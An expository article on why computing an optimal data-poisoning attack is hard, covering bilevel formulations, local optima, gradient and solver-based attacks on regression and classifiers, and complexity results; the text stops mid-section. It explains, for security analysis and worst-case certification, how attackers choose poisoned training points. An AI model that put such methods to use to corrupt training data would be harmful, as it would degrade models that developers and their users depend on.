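# Why Optimal Data Poisoning Is Hard to Compute

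## What must an attacker solve to poison a training set optimally?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. Training fits the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to a collection of examples. Anyone who can add or alter examples therefore has some influence over the parameters and every later prediction. Attackers have many opportunities to do this because developers take much of their data from the web, users and outside suppliers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attack on the email filter SpamBayes. The attacker fills spam with words typical of legitimate email. After the filter trains on those messages, it gives legitimate email a higher spam score.

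To poison a training set optimally, an attacker must find the change that does the most damage out of all the changes they could make. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, trained a classifier on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart (7 from 1, for example), then added a single malicious image. In the runs they showed, the error rate rose from 2–5% to 15–20%. They found the image by starting from a mislabelled digit and repeatedly adjusting its pixels in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss, until further steps hardly helped. Their method cannot determine whether a quite different image would have done more damage, because that requires finding the optimal attack.

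### The bilevel program

Write $D$ for the clean training set. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{D' \in \mathcal{T}_B(D)} J(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{v} L(v; D').$$

- $D'$ is the poisoned training set, and $\mathcal{T}_B(D)$ is the collection of all training sets that the attacker can make from $D$ within a budget $B$.
- $L(v; D')$ is the training loss, which measures how badly parameters $v$ fit the poisoned data. The "argmin" is the set of parameters at which this loss is smallest.
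- $w$ stands for the parameters that training returns.
- $J(w)$ is the damage, usually the trained model's loss on clean examples that the attacker has set aside for the purpose.

A bilevel program is an optimisation problem with a second optimisation problem among its constraints. Here, the outer problem is the attacker's choice of $D'$ and the inner problem is the victim's training. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, set out this form as a general framework for attacks on training data. Goldblum and colleagues go further and view poisoning as fundamentally a bilevel problem, and attacks that look quite different as heuristics for solving it.

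Notice that the attacker never chooses $w$. The attacker chooses $D'$, training turns $D'$ into $w$, and only then does $w$ determine the damage. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) locates the trouble here: gradient descent can handle the inner problem, but the damage depends on the poison only indirectly, through the trained weights. The rule that takes a training set to the parameters training may return is the solution map. If it returns a single $w(D')$, the attacker can substitute it into the damage and get a function of the data alone, $F(D') = J(w(D'))$, the attacker's objective. (If it returns several, someone must decide whether the attacker gets the best of them or the worst, the "optimistic" and "pessimistic" conventions.)

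A toy case shows the structure of the attacker's problem. The training set holds the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the victim estimates one parameter by least squares, which gives their average, 2. The attacker may add one number $x$ between 0 and 10, and the damage is the squared distance between the new estimate and the old one. Training now returns $w = (6+x)/4$, so the attacker's objective is $F(x) = ((x-2)/4)^2$. The global optimum is $x = 10$, where the damage is 4. At $x = 0$ the damage is only 0.25, but every small permitted change reduces it, so $x = 0$ is a local optimum. An attacker who starts at $x = 1$ and makes only small changes that increase the damage ends at 0, with one sixteenth of the maximum damage.

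An attacker with one number to choose can plot the curve and see both peaks. A real attack may involve thousands of pixel values, and the attacker often has only enough computation to climb from a starting point. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop, in which the attacker trains the model on the current poison, adjusts the poison to increase the damage, and repeats until the damage levels off. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) notes that gradient methods for such programs may find a local optimum rather than the global one.

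To solve the program, the attacker must also know the training data and the victim's algorithm. Biggio and colleagues call knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic, but defend the assumption because it yields a worst-case analysis. This is useful to a defender because an attacker who knows less can do no more damage.

### What the attacker may change

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, warn that the difficulty of the problem depends critically on the attack setting, and a large part of that setting is the collection $\mathcal{T}_B(D)$. If the attacker adds points, as in the digit experiment, a natural budget is a fraction of the training set. For a training set of 1,000 examples, a 3% budget allows 30 poisoned ones.

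The attacker may instead alter examples already present. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker choose up to $n$ examples and change each of their features (the numbers that describe an example) by at most a fixed amount. The attacker may also flip labels and leave the features unchanged. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) caps the number of changed labels at $r$. In regression the label is a real number, so the attacker can shift it a little instead of flipping it, and *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) limits the total size of these shifts.

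Finally, an attacker can remove examples. Sosnin and colleagues combine removal with addition in a substitution attack, which replaces up to $n$ examples with arbitrary ones. Mei and Zhu cover additions, removals and changes with a single count, the number of items that appear in either the original or the poisoned training set but not both. A changed example therefore counts twice, once as the old item and once as the new. They also consider weighting each item, so that flipping some labels counts for more than flipping others.

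An optimal attack may not exist if only the number of added points is limited. Biggio and colleagues found that for a linear classifier the validation error surface has no upper bound as the added point moves away from the data, so they had to confine the point to a box.

### The victims

Least-squares regression is the simplest victim. It predicts a number $y$ from features $x$ as $w \cdot x$, and training minimises $\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2$. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda \|w\|^2$ with $\lambda > 0$, which keeps the parameters small and makes the solution unique:

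$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the feature vectors, $y$ lists the responses and $I$ is the identity matrix. This is as friendly as an inner problem gets, because the formula replaces it outright. The responses enter linearly. The features enter through a matrix inverse, which is less friendly.

The linear support vector machine (SVM) sorts examples into two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. It computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ and predicts the score's sign. Training minimises

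$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\, 1 - y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)\bigr),$$

where $C$ sets the weight of the examples against the penalty. The second term is the hinge loss. An example costs nothing if its score has the right sign and a size of at least 1; otherwise the cost grows in a straight line. The graph of the hinge loss therefore has a kink where label times score equals 1.

All of these training losses are convex, meaning a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum, so the victim's own problem is tractable.

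A neural network trained by gradient descent is a different sort of victim. Training starts from some initial weights and repeats the step

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t; D'),$$

usually with the gradient computed on a small batch of examples, where $\eta$ is the step size. The loss is not convex, and the weights at which training stops need not minimise anything. Sosnin and colleagues deal with this by replacing the argmin with $w = M(D')$, where $M$ is the entire training procedure, including the initial weights and the order of the examples. That makes the program exact for one particular training run. Attacks on neural networks more often approximate the inner problem: Goldblum and colleagues describe methods that run several steps of gradient descent and then differentiate back through those steps to find out how the poison should change.

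### Overall accuracy or one chosen prediction

An indiscriminate (or untargeted) attack tries to make the model worse overall. Biggio and colleagues did this by maximising the hinge loss on 500 validation images, as a stand-in for the error rate. They needed a stand-in because the number of mistakes on clean examples changes in steps, and gradient ascent has no slope to follow between steps.

A targeted attack tries to change the model's answer on one chosen input. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, give the example of a loan applicant who poisons a lender's data to get a loan approved. In a dataset with thousands of handwritten digits, they found a test image of a 0 that a linear classifier could label as a 4 after just two changes to the training labels. (Their attacker does not know the victim's training procedure.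 It counts as success if some linear classifier fits all the poisoned labels and gives the target the desired label.)

Both aims fit the same program. *Wild Patterns* (2017) switches from one to the other by reversing a sign, so that the attacker minimises the loss on a label of the attacker's choice instead of maximising the loss on the true labels. The program also covers other kinds of damage. For example, Mei and Zhu let the attacker alter 101 years of records of frozen days on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin so that the regression no longer showed a warming trend.

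Lowering overall accuracy is the older and broader problem, but many of the exact results concern a single prediction, which the attack either changes or doesn't. Adding up single-prediction results gives only an upper bound on the overall damage, and that bound may be loose. For example, suppose that for each of 30 test images, some set of five label flips changes the model's answer. Each image may need a different five, so five flips may not be enough to change all 30 answers at once.

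### Two forms of the question

An attacker can look for the most damage that a fixed budget allows, or for the smallest budget that achieves a given amount of damage. These are two forms of the same problem. Let $J^*(B)$ be the most damage that a budget $B$ allows. A larger budget permits everything that a smaller one does, so $J^*$ never falls as $B$ grows. An attacker who can compute $J^*$ can therefore find the smallest sufficient budget by binary search, which takes at most ten computations for whole-number budgets up to 1,000. Conversely, an attacker who can compute the smallest budget for any amount of damage can approximate $J^*(B)$ as closely as needed by trying a series of damage levels.

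For a single prediction, it is more natural to use the second form and find the fewest flips that change the answer. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report the largest number of flips guaranteed not to change the prediction, which is one less than that minimum. Gupta and colleagues report the minimum itself, so their figures are one higher for the same degree of safety.

Papers also differ on whether the attacker minimises or maximises the objective. Mei and Zhu have the attacker minimise the sum of "risk" (how far the model is from what the attacker wants) and "effort" (the size of the change). From here on, the attacker maximises $J$, and the budget caps effort.

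### What "hard" means

Complexity theory sorts problems by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. An algorithm counts as fast if that number is at most a polynomial in the input size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some fast algorithm can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a solution that a fast algorithm can check.

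*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check 300 given names by looking up just 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find the names that is significantly faster than trying every group.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is called NP-complete. The friends problem is NP-complete when the group size isn't fixed, and so are tens of thousands of other problems. Either all NP-complete problems have fast algorithms or none do. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that none do, but the question is still open.

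To apply this to poisoning, we replace the maximisation with a yes-or-no question: is there a $D'$ within the budget that does damage of at least $\tau$? When training is fast and has a single solution, we can easily check a proposed $D'$ by retraining and measuring the damage. But the number of candidates grows rapidly with the budget. With 100 training examples, there are about 75 million ways to flip exactly five labels and 17 trillion ways to flip ten, so *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) dismisses retraining for every subset as impractical. These counts don't prove that the problem is hard, since a clever algorithm might avoid the enumeration. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so brute force may still solve a particular small dataset with a budget of two flips in seconds.

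An optimal attack is hard to compute for several separate reasons. Some bilevel programs are NP-hard, so no general method solves all of them in polynomial time unless P equals NP. The attacker's objective can have many local optima even when the victim's training loss is convex. The training problem can have more than one solution, or one that changes abruptly after a tiny change in the data. A loss with a kink, such as the hinge loss, can leave the attacker's objective without a gradient at some points. Labels and categorical features take discrete values, so the attacker has to search through combinations instead of following a gradient.

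## Why is the problem nonconvex even when training is convex?

Convex training means that the victim's loss is convex in the parameters when the data are fixed. But the attacker changes the data, so the attacker's problem can still be nonconvex, even in a regression with one parameter and one poison point.

### One poison point, three local maxima

The clean training set has two points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The victim fits a line through the origin, $y = wx$, by least squares, which gives a slope of 1 on the clean data. The attacker adds one point with label −1 and chooses its position $x$ between −5 and 5. The damage is the squared error of the fitted line at the validation point (1, 1).

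For any fixed $x$ the training loss is $2(w-1)^2 + (wx+1)^2$, a parabola in $w$ with a single minimum. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$(2+x^2)\,w = 2 - x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w(x) = \frac{2-x}{2+x^2}.$$

Substituting this slope into the damage gives the attacker's objective:

$$F(x) = \bigl(1 - w(x)\bigr)^2 = \left(\frac{x^2+x}{x^2+2}\right)^2.$$

The poison point does no damage at two positions. At $x=-1$ it coincides with a clean point, and at $x=0$ it cannot tilt a line that has to pass through the origin. The fraction inside the square has derivative $(2+4x-x^2)/(x^2+2)^2$, which is zero at $x = 2 \pm \sqrt{6}$, and both of these values are local maxima of $F$. The edge $x=-5$ is a third local maximum, because the damage increases as the point moves left toward it.

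Where gradient ascent ends depends on where it starts:

| Start | Damage at start | End | Damage at end | Fitted slope at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.111 | −5 | 0.549 | 0.259 |
| −0.3 | 0.010 | −0.449 | 0.013 | 1.112 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 4.449 | 1.237 | −0.112 |

In every run, the victim solves its problem exactly, and the gradient is exact. But to get from −2 to the best position, the attacker would have to pass through $x=-1$ and $x=0$, where the damage is zero, and a method that only increases the damage won't do that. The run from −0.3 ends with about 1% of the possible damage.

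### Products of data and parameters

The training equation above contains the term $x^2 w$, a product of the attacker's variable and the victim's. The pairs $(x, w)$ that satisfy the equation are the outcomes the attacker can bring about. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. This set isn't convex, because it contains (−1, 1) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint (−0.5, 1). With the poison point at −0.5, training returns a slope of 1.11. This rise in the slope between the two pairs produces the nearly worthless local maximum at −0.449.

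The same thing happens with more features. For ridge regression with one poison point $(x_p, y_p)$, the KKT conditions, which here just say that the gradient of the training loss is zero, are

$$\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i + (w \cdot x_p - y_p)\,x_p + \lambda w = 0.$$

When the data is fixed, these equations are linear in $w$, which is why training is easy. When $x_p$ is also unknown, they contain products of a weight and two features. Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025) note in *Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* that a solver can introduce new variables to turn products of three continuous unknowns into products of two. Equations containing products of two unknowns still generally describe nonconvex sets.

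Local maxima also arise because the attacker maximises an error, and a convex function can have several local maxima on the boundary of its domain. The attacker who added one number to 1, 2 and 3 faced this problem. The estimate was linear in the added number, so the pairs of data and parameters formed a straight segment, but the objective still had two peaks. An attacker who only shifts the responses in ridge regression faces the same problem, since the fitted weights are linear in the responses.

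Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) separated the two sources in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*. Logistic regression is a classifier that turns a score into a probability, and with a ridge penalty its training problem has exactly one solution. They used the training equations to rewrite the damage as a concave function, for which any local maximum over a convex set is also a global maximum. They then changed variables to make the gradient equation linear. One equation per poison point still contained products of unknowns, such as a weight times a rescaled feature. Without those equations the problem would be convex, so in this formulation the products account for all of the nonconvexity.

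### Several poison points

An attacker who adds 30 points, each with 35 numerical features, must choose 1,050 numbers. All the points affect the same fitted parameters, so the best position for one depends on where the others are.

The simplest way to place several points is to put the first in its best position, freeze it, and then place the next. Suppose the attacker in the slope example may add a second point, also with label −1. The first point goes to 4.449. With that point frozen, the best position for the second is 2.823, and the damage is 1.386. The best pair has both points at 2.414 and does damage of 1.457. The first point went too far out because the attacker chose its position as if it were the only one. Going back and re-optimising the first point raises the damage to 1.452, which closes most of the gap.

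*Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) studies learned indexes, database structures that use a regression line to predict where a key sits in a sorted list. The attacker inserts unused whole-number keys, which shifts the rank of every larger key, and tries to maximise the mean squared error (MSE) of the line refitted to the enlarged list. The error from a single inserted key can have many local maxima, but the paper proves that they all lie next to existing keys, so the attacker can try each one.

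With two keys to insert, this is no longer enough. Sato and colleagues give the example of a list with keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39. The best single insertion is 12, and the best addition to that is 10, for an MSE of 0.560. The best pair is 37 and 38, for an MSE of 0.602. As a first choice, 12 beats 37 by less than 0.001. But once 10 and 12 are in place, replacing either key alone cannot increase the error. An attacker who revisits the keys one at a time, trying every position for each, will stay at 10 and 12, because reaching the better pair requires moving both keys at once.

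Stopping early made only a modest difference in that setting. Choosing keys one at a time gave at least 93.3% of the optimal error in all 3,000 small cases that Sato and colleagues could solve exactly. A follow-up, *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (2026), tries placing all the inserted keys in one consecutive block, which is faster than choosing them one at a time and reaches the global optimum in the vast majority of cases. Both results rely on keys lying on a line, so they are weak evidence about regression with dozens of features.

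### Gradient attacks on regression

The first systematic study of poisoning against linear regression came from Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*. Their attack needs to know how the trained parameters respond when a poison point moves. To find out, they differentiate the training equation, which has to keep holding as the point moves. In the slope example this gives

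$$(2+x^2)\frac{dw}{dx} + 2xw = -1,$$

so at $x=1$, where $w=1/3$, the slope changes at a rate of $-5/9$. With many parameters, the same step gives a system of linear equations. (This requires a smooth training loss; kinks cause separate trouble.)

The attack starts from copies of random training examples with their responses flipped. It moves one point at a time along its gradient, retrains the model after each move, and sweeps through the whole set repeatedly.

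Jagielski and colleagues tested this on house prices, loan interest rates and doses of the blood thinner warfarin, with 1,400 records from each dataset and poison making up 4–20% of the training set. They scaled all responses to between 0 and 1. On house prices with LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights, their strongest attack produced an MSE 6.83 times that of a baseline adapted from earlier attacks on classifiers.

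The same experiments give good evidence that the searches stopped short of the optimum. In one comparison on house prices with 20% poison, two searches had the same objective, could adjust the same features and responses, and differed only in how they set the initial responses. One started from $1-y$ and ended with an MSE of 0.052, while the other first rounded $1-y$ to 0 or 1 and ended with 0.172.

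Jagielski and colleagues also optimised poison points on a substitute dataset and used them against the real model. An optimal attacker can't gain from knowing less, yet on house prices with LASSO these points produced an MSE 78% higher than points optimised on the real training data. On the loan data, an attack that needs little computation, drawing random points and pushing them to the corners of the allowed range, beat the best gradient attack by 11%. The searches didn't maximise test error directly, which could explain small reversals but less easily a gap of 78%.

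Later gradient attacks differ in how they handle multiple points. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, optimise each new point on a dataset that includes the earlier ones. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) optimises a batch of points together, which allows coordinated moves but still follows a local gradient.

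### General nonlinear solvers

Another approach is to solve the whole problem with a general-purpose solver. Şuvak, Anjos and colleagues (2021) replaced the victim's training problem with its optimality conditions in *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization*. The result is a single nonlinear program whose variables are the poison points and the regression weights, so a commercial solver can choose all the poison points at once. They also tried an iterative version that chooses some of the points at a time, and both versions outperformed a benchmark attack on two datasets.

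Guedes-Ayala and colleagues describe the solutions as locally optimal, and there is no reason to expect better from the reformulation alone. In the slope example, the solver would move along the curve $(2+x^2)w = 2-x$, where the damage has the same three local maxima as before. The reformulation does, however, let the solver adjust many points and weights together.

The iterative version freezes each batch of points before adding the next, so it can go wrong in the same way as the attack that froze the first point at 4.449. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues instead put all the poison points into the training set from the start and re-optimised one batch at a time while holding the others fixed. They used 300 training examples from each of two datasets, left the categorical features unchanged, and averaged over ten random splits of the data. The MSE rose in every setting, by 0.01% to 7.79%. The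 gains were larger on house prices, with 35 numerical features, than on the health data, with three, and they shrank as the ridge penalty grew.

These gains prove that the frozen-batch attacks were not optimal, but they don't show how much more damage was possible. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how close their own attacks come to the optimum.

### What random restarts can establish

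Because the result depends on the starting point, the usual remedy is to run the search from several random starts and keep the best result. Costa and colleagues did this with five starts per attack on eight classification datasets. On a dataset of genuine and forged banknotes, the attacks reduced test accuracy by 13 percentage points with a 5% budget and by 29 points with a 20% budget. All five starts together took less than a second on average, except on the largest dataset.

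Every restart yields an attack that the attacker could carry out, so the best one gives a lower bound on the maximum damage. If two runs end with different amounts of damage, the weaker one is not a global optimum. But even if all the runs end with the same damage, there may be a better attack that none of the starting points led to.

If a random start leads to the global optimum with probability $p$, then $k$ independent starts all miss it with probability $(1-p)^k$. In the slope example, every start above 0 leads to the best position, so $p = 1/2$ and five starts all miss only about 3% of the time. If $p$ were 1 in 1,000, five starts would all miss 99.5% of the time, and the attacker would need about 3,000 starts to reduce the chance of missing to 5%. In a real attack, nobody knows $p$. It could be tiny when there are many poison points, since a start may need to put most of them in the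 right region at once.

Proving that an attack is optimal requires an upper bound on the damage any attack could do. Costa and colleagues tried to get one with a global solver, which divides the variables' possible values into smaller and smaller regions and bounds the damage in each. They ran it for an hour on each of 128 combinations of eight datasets, four budgets and four versions of the method. None of the runs proved that an attack was optimal. For the banknotes with a 5% budget, the best attack they found raised the total training loss on clean data to 210, but after an hour the solver's upper bound was still about 249.

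## How hard are bilevel programs in the worst case?

A global solver may fail to finish within an hour because of the solver rather than the problem. Complexity theory studies whether any algorithm could be fast on every problem of a given kind. The results are discouraging even for the simplest bilevel programs, and they get worse as the inner problem gets harder.

The simplest kind of bilevel program is the bilevel linear program, in which the outer and inner problems both have linear objectives and linear constraints. Polynomial-time algorithms for a single linear program date from 1979, but nesting one linear program inside another makes the problem NP-hard. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) credits the first proof of this to Jeroslow, in 1985.

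This literature calls the outer decision-maker the leader and the inner one the follower. In poisoning, the attacker leads and the victim's training follows.

### Yes-or-no choices from continuous variables

Suppose the leader picks a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and the follower then solves

$$\max_y \; y \quad \text{subject to} \quad y \le x, \quad y \le 1-x, \quad y \ge 0.$$

The follower raises $y$ until it meets the lower of the two limits, so $y = \min(x, 1-x)$. For example, $y=0.3$ when $x=0.3$, and $y=0.1$ when $x=0.9$. Since $y$ is zero only at $x=0$ and $x=1$, a leader who needs $y=0$ has to choose one of those two values. This makes $x$ a yes-or-no choice even though neither problem contains a whole-number constraint.

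The follower's objective is essential to this. If the leader controlled both variables, $x=0.5$ and $y=0$ would satisfy every inequality.

Ben-Ayed and Blair (1988), in *Computational Difficulties of Bilevel Linear Programming*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 1990, used one copy of this device per item to encode the knapsack problem. Given natural numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and a limit $B$, the task is to choose the numbers with the largest sum that does not exceed $B$. Their leader chooses each $x_i$ between 0 and 1 to solve

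$$\max_x \; \sum_i a_i x_i - M \sum_i y_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i a_i x_i \le B,$$

and the follower replies with $y_i = \min(x_i, 1-x_i)$. The constant $M$ makes fractions expensive.

If the numbers are 4, 6 and 7 and the limit is 12, the best choice without fractions is 4 and 7, which sum to 11. With fractions, the leader could take all of 6 and six sevenths of 7, for a sum of 12. That makes one of the replies 1/7, so with $M=50$ a penalty of 7.1 reduces the leader's score to 4.9. With $M=1$ the score would be 11.9, higher than the 11 without fractions. Ben-Ayed and Blair proved that a fractional choice is never optimal if $M$ exceeds the square of the largest number, which is 49 here. A fast algorithm for bilevel linear programs would therefore also solve knapsack problems quickly, and knapsack is NP-hard.

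The example also has many local maxima. Six of the eight subsets of 4, 6 and 7 fit within the limit, and each is a local maximum because a small step towards a fraction loses 50 per unit and gains at most 7. With 30 numbers, there can be about a billion local maxima.

Ben-Ayed and Blair also showed that two published algorithms proposed as exact can miss the optimum. One of them, grid search, looks for a weighted average of the leader's and follower's objectives whose maximum is also the bilevel optimum. In the counterexample, the leader maximises $x+y$, the follower minimises $y$, and the constraints are $4x+3y \ge 19$, $x+2y \le 11$ and $3x+y \le 13$. The leader's best outcome is $(1,5)$, where $x+y=6$. For any weights, however, the weighted average is exactly 1 higher at $(3,4)$ than at $(1,5)$, even though the follower would never choose $y=4$ when $x=3$. Grid search ends at $(4,1)$,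 where $x+y=5$, which is the worst outcome the leader can bring about.

### Why linear programs stay within NP

NP-hardness is only a lower limit on difficulty. Proving that bilevel linear programs are no harder than NP requires showing that whenever the leader can reach a given value, there is short evidence of it. The solution itself could serve as this evidence, but its numbers might be too long to write down. Buchheim (2023) found no published proof that these programs are in NP and supplied one in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations*.

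Buchheim's evidence is a basis, a list of the inner variables that may be non-zero at a corner of the follower's feasible set. Once the list is fixed, linear equations and inequalities can express the follower's optimality, and the whole problem becomes an ordinary linear program, so all the difficulty lies in choosing the right list. In the knapsack example, the list in effect records whether each $y_i$ meets the limit $x_i$ or the limit $1-x_i$. The proof also covers the pessimistic convention, with a few more lists as evidence, so bilevel linear programs are NP-complete in both versions.

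The KKT conditions of a linear inner problem include many pairs of quantities, and at least one quantity in each pair must be zero. A common approach gives each pair a 0-or-1 variable that forces one quantity to zero and limits the other to at most a large constant, again called $M$. If $M$ is too small, the reformulation can exclude the true optimum, and the solver may report a worse solution as optimal. Buchheim showed how to compute a safe $M$ in polynomial time, but *On the Complexity of Finding Locally Optimal Solutions in Bilevel Linear Optimization* (Prokopyev and Ralphs, 2024) describes its size as impractical. Guessing a smaller $M$ is risky because no polynomial-time method can check every guess unless P equals NP.

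### One outer variable is enough

Sugishita and Carvalho proved that bilevel linear programs with one outer variable are NP-complete, even with no outer constraints and with every variable confined to values between 0 and 1. Some problems with one outer variable are still easy. For example, an attacker who adds a single number to 1, 2 and 3 can plot the damage and read off the maximum.

In their construction, the leader encodes $n$ yes-or-no choices in the base-3 digits of one number $\theta$, and the follower decodes them. For two choices, the code is as follows.

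| Range of $\theta$ | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/9 | no | no |
| 2/9 to 1/3 | no | yes |
| 2/3 to 7/9 | yes | no |
| 8/9 to 1 | yes | yes |

In the gaps between these ranges, at least one unpacked value lies between 0 and 1, and a penalty keeps the leader out of them. With 30 choices there are about a billion ranges, each about $5 \times 10^{-15}$ wide, so a plot would need an extremely fine grid to show them.

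The follower then applies the unpacked choices to a logical formula. The leader can achieve a value of 1 if some combination of choices makes the formula true, and only 0 otherwise. Deciding whether such a combination exists is a standard NP-complete problem. Approximating the optimum is therefore also hard, because an estimate within 0.4 of it would reveal whether it is 0 or 1.

Restricting the inner problem helps more. Sugishita and Carvalho cite earlier results that give polynomial-time algorithms when the number of inner variables or inner constraints stays fixed as the rest of the program grows. In poisoning, the inner variables include the model's parameters, so these results are most useful for very small models.

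### Even a local optimum can be hard to find

An attacker who can't find the global optimum might settle for a local one. Prokopyev and Ralphs illustrate the difference with a follower who replies $y = \min(x, 1-x)$ and a leader who maximises $x - \tfrac{3}{2}y$. The leader's value falls from 0 at $x=0$, a local optimum, to −0.25 at $x=0.5$, then climbs to 1 at $x=1$, the global optimum.

With one outer variable, a local optimum can be found in polynomial time, even when the global optimum is NP-hard to find. Sugishita and Carvalho give an algorithm that works because the leader's value is continuous and piecewise linear. It checks the slope at the middle of the interval, keeps a half that must contain a local optimum, and repeats.

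This doesn't carry over to programs with many outer variables. Earlier work had shown that checking whether a given point is a local optimum is NP-hard, but some other local optimum might still have been easy to find. Prokopyev and Ralphs ruled this out, assuming P differs from NP. They proved that, for any constant $c>0$, finding a leader's choice within distance $cn$ of any local optimum is NP-hard, where $n$ is proportional to the total number of variables.

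The proof starts from the reverse of the Facebook problem: deciding whether a network contains a group of a given size in which no two people are friends. This is also NP-complete. From the network, Prokopyev and Ralphs build a bilevel linear program with a suitable constraint on how far the leader can move. If no such group exists, the only local optimum is at the origin. If one exists, every local optimum is at least $3cn$ away from the origin. No point can be within $cn$ of both the origin and a point that far away, so finding any point within $cn$ of a local optimum is enough to determine whether the group exists.

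The follower in this construction always has exactly one best reply, so the hardness doesn't depend on how ties are broken. The result means that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can reach a local maximum, or even come close, on every bilevel linear program. Gradient ascent can still end at a local maximum on a particular problem, as it did in the slope example.

### Whole-number and nonconvex inner problems

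In all of these programs the follower's problem is easy, so a leader's proposal is easy to check by solving the inner problem and looking at the result. If the inner variables must be integers, or the inner loss is nonconvex, the check can itself be NP-hard, because it requires showing that no other reply would be better for the follower.

The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains questions of this form: is there a choice such that every reply satisfies some condition that a fast algorithm can test? NP questions have no replies, only a choice that must pass a fast test. For example, is there a whole number from 10 to 13 that no subset of 4, 6 and 7 adds up to? The answer is yes, because no subset adds up to 12, but confirming this means ruling out all eight subsets. With 60 large numbers there are about a quintillion subsets, and nobody knows a kind of short proof that would always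 make this search unnecessary.

Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025) turned this question into a bilevel program in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*. The leader's variables encode the proposed number in binary, and the follower looks for a subset that adds up to it. The outer and inner objectives are polynomials of degree at most five, and the follower's variables lie in a box. Deciding whether the optimal value of such a program is below a given threshold is therefore at least as hard as every problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

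In *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming*, Sugishita and Carvalho (2026) proved that bilevel programs with linear objectives and whole-number variables are complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. This means that they belong to that level and are as hard as anything in it. Jeroslow had proved this for 0-or-1 variables in 1985. For general whole numbers, the missing step for 40 years was a proof that an optimal solution never needs impossibly long numbers. The result holds even when every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1, so the difficulty doesn't come from large coefficients.

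They also compared what happens when some of the dimensions stay fixed:

| What stays fixed | Continuous variables | Whole-number variables |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | NP-complete | Complete for the second level |
| Number of outer variables | NP-complete | Complete for the second level |
| Number of inner variables | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Total number of variables | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

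*Proximity-based approximation algorithms for integer bilevel programs* (2024) proves that, under the pessimistic convention, whole-number bilevel programs remain at least as hard as the second level of the polynomial hierarchy even when their objectives are convex and quadratic.

Convex training avoids this step up in complexity because we can still check a proposed attack quickly by retraining. This also holds for label flips, where the attacker chooses discrete labels but the victim still solves a convex problem. As long as training has a single solution, deciding whether an attack can do a given amount of damage stays in NP.

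A neural network's training loss is nonconvex, so this argument fails if the bilevel program requires the global minimum of that loss. The argument holds if the program instead specifies a training run, as Sosnin and colleagues do, because we can check the attack by repeating the run.

Adding rounds of decisions can also make a program harder to solve. According to *The computational complexity of multi-level linear programs* (1992), programs with $L+1$ linear levels are as hard as level $L$ of the polynomial hierarchy. Two-level programs therefore correspond to NP, and three-level programs to the second level of the hierarchy. A poisoning problem would have three levels if a defender first chose a countermeasure, the attacker then responded, and training came last.

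### How irregular the leader's objective can be

Bolte and colleagues also studied the shape of the leader's objective after substituting the follower's reply. Their leader minimises this objective, so the graphs must be flipped vertically for an attacker who maximises damage.

Bolte and colleagues proved that every lower semicontinuous function that is finite somewhere, never equals minus infinity, and has a closed domain (the set of points where its value is finite) is the objective of some bilevel program whose outer and inner objectives are both infinitely differentiable. A lower semicontinuous function may jump, but its value at a point is never above the limit of its values along a sequence approaching that point.

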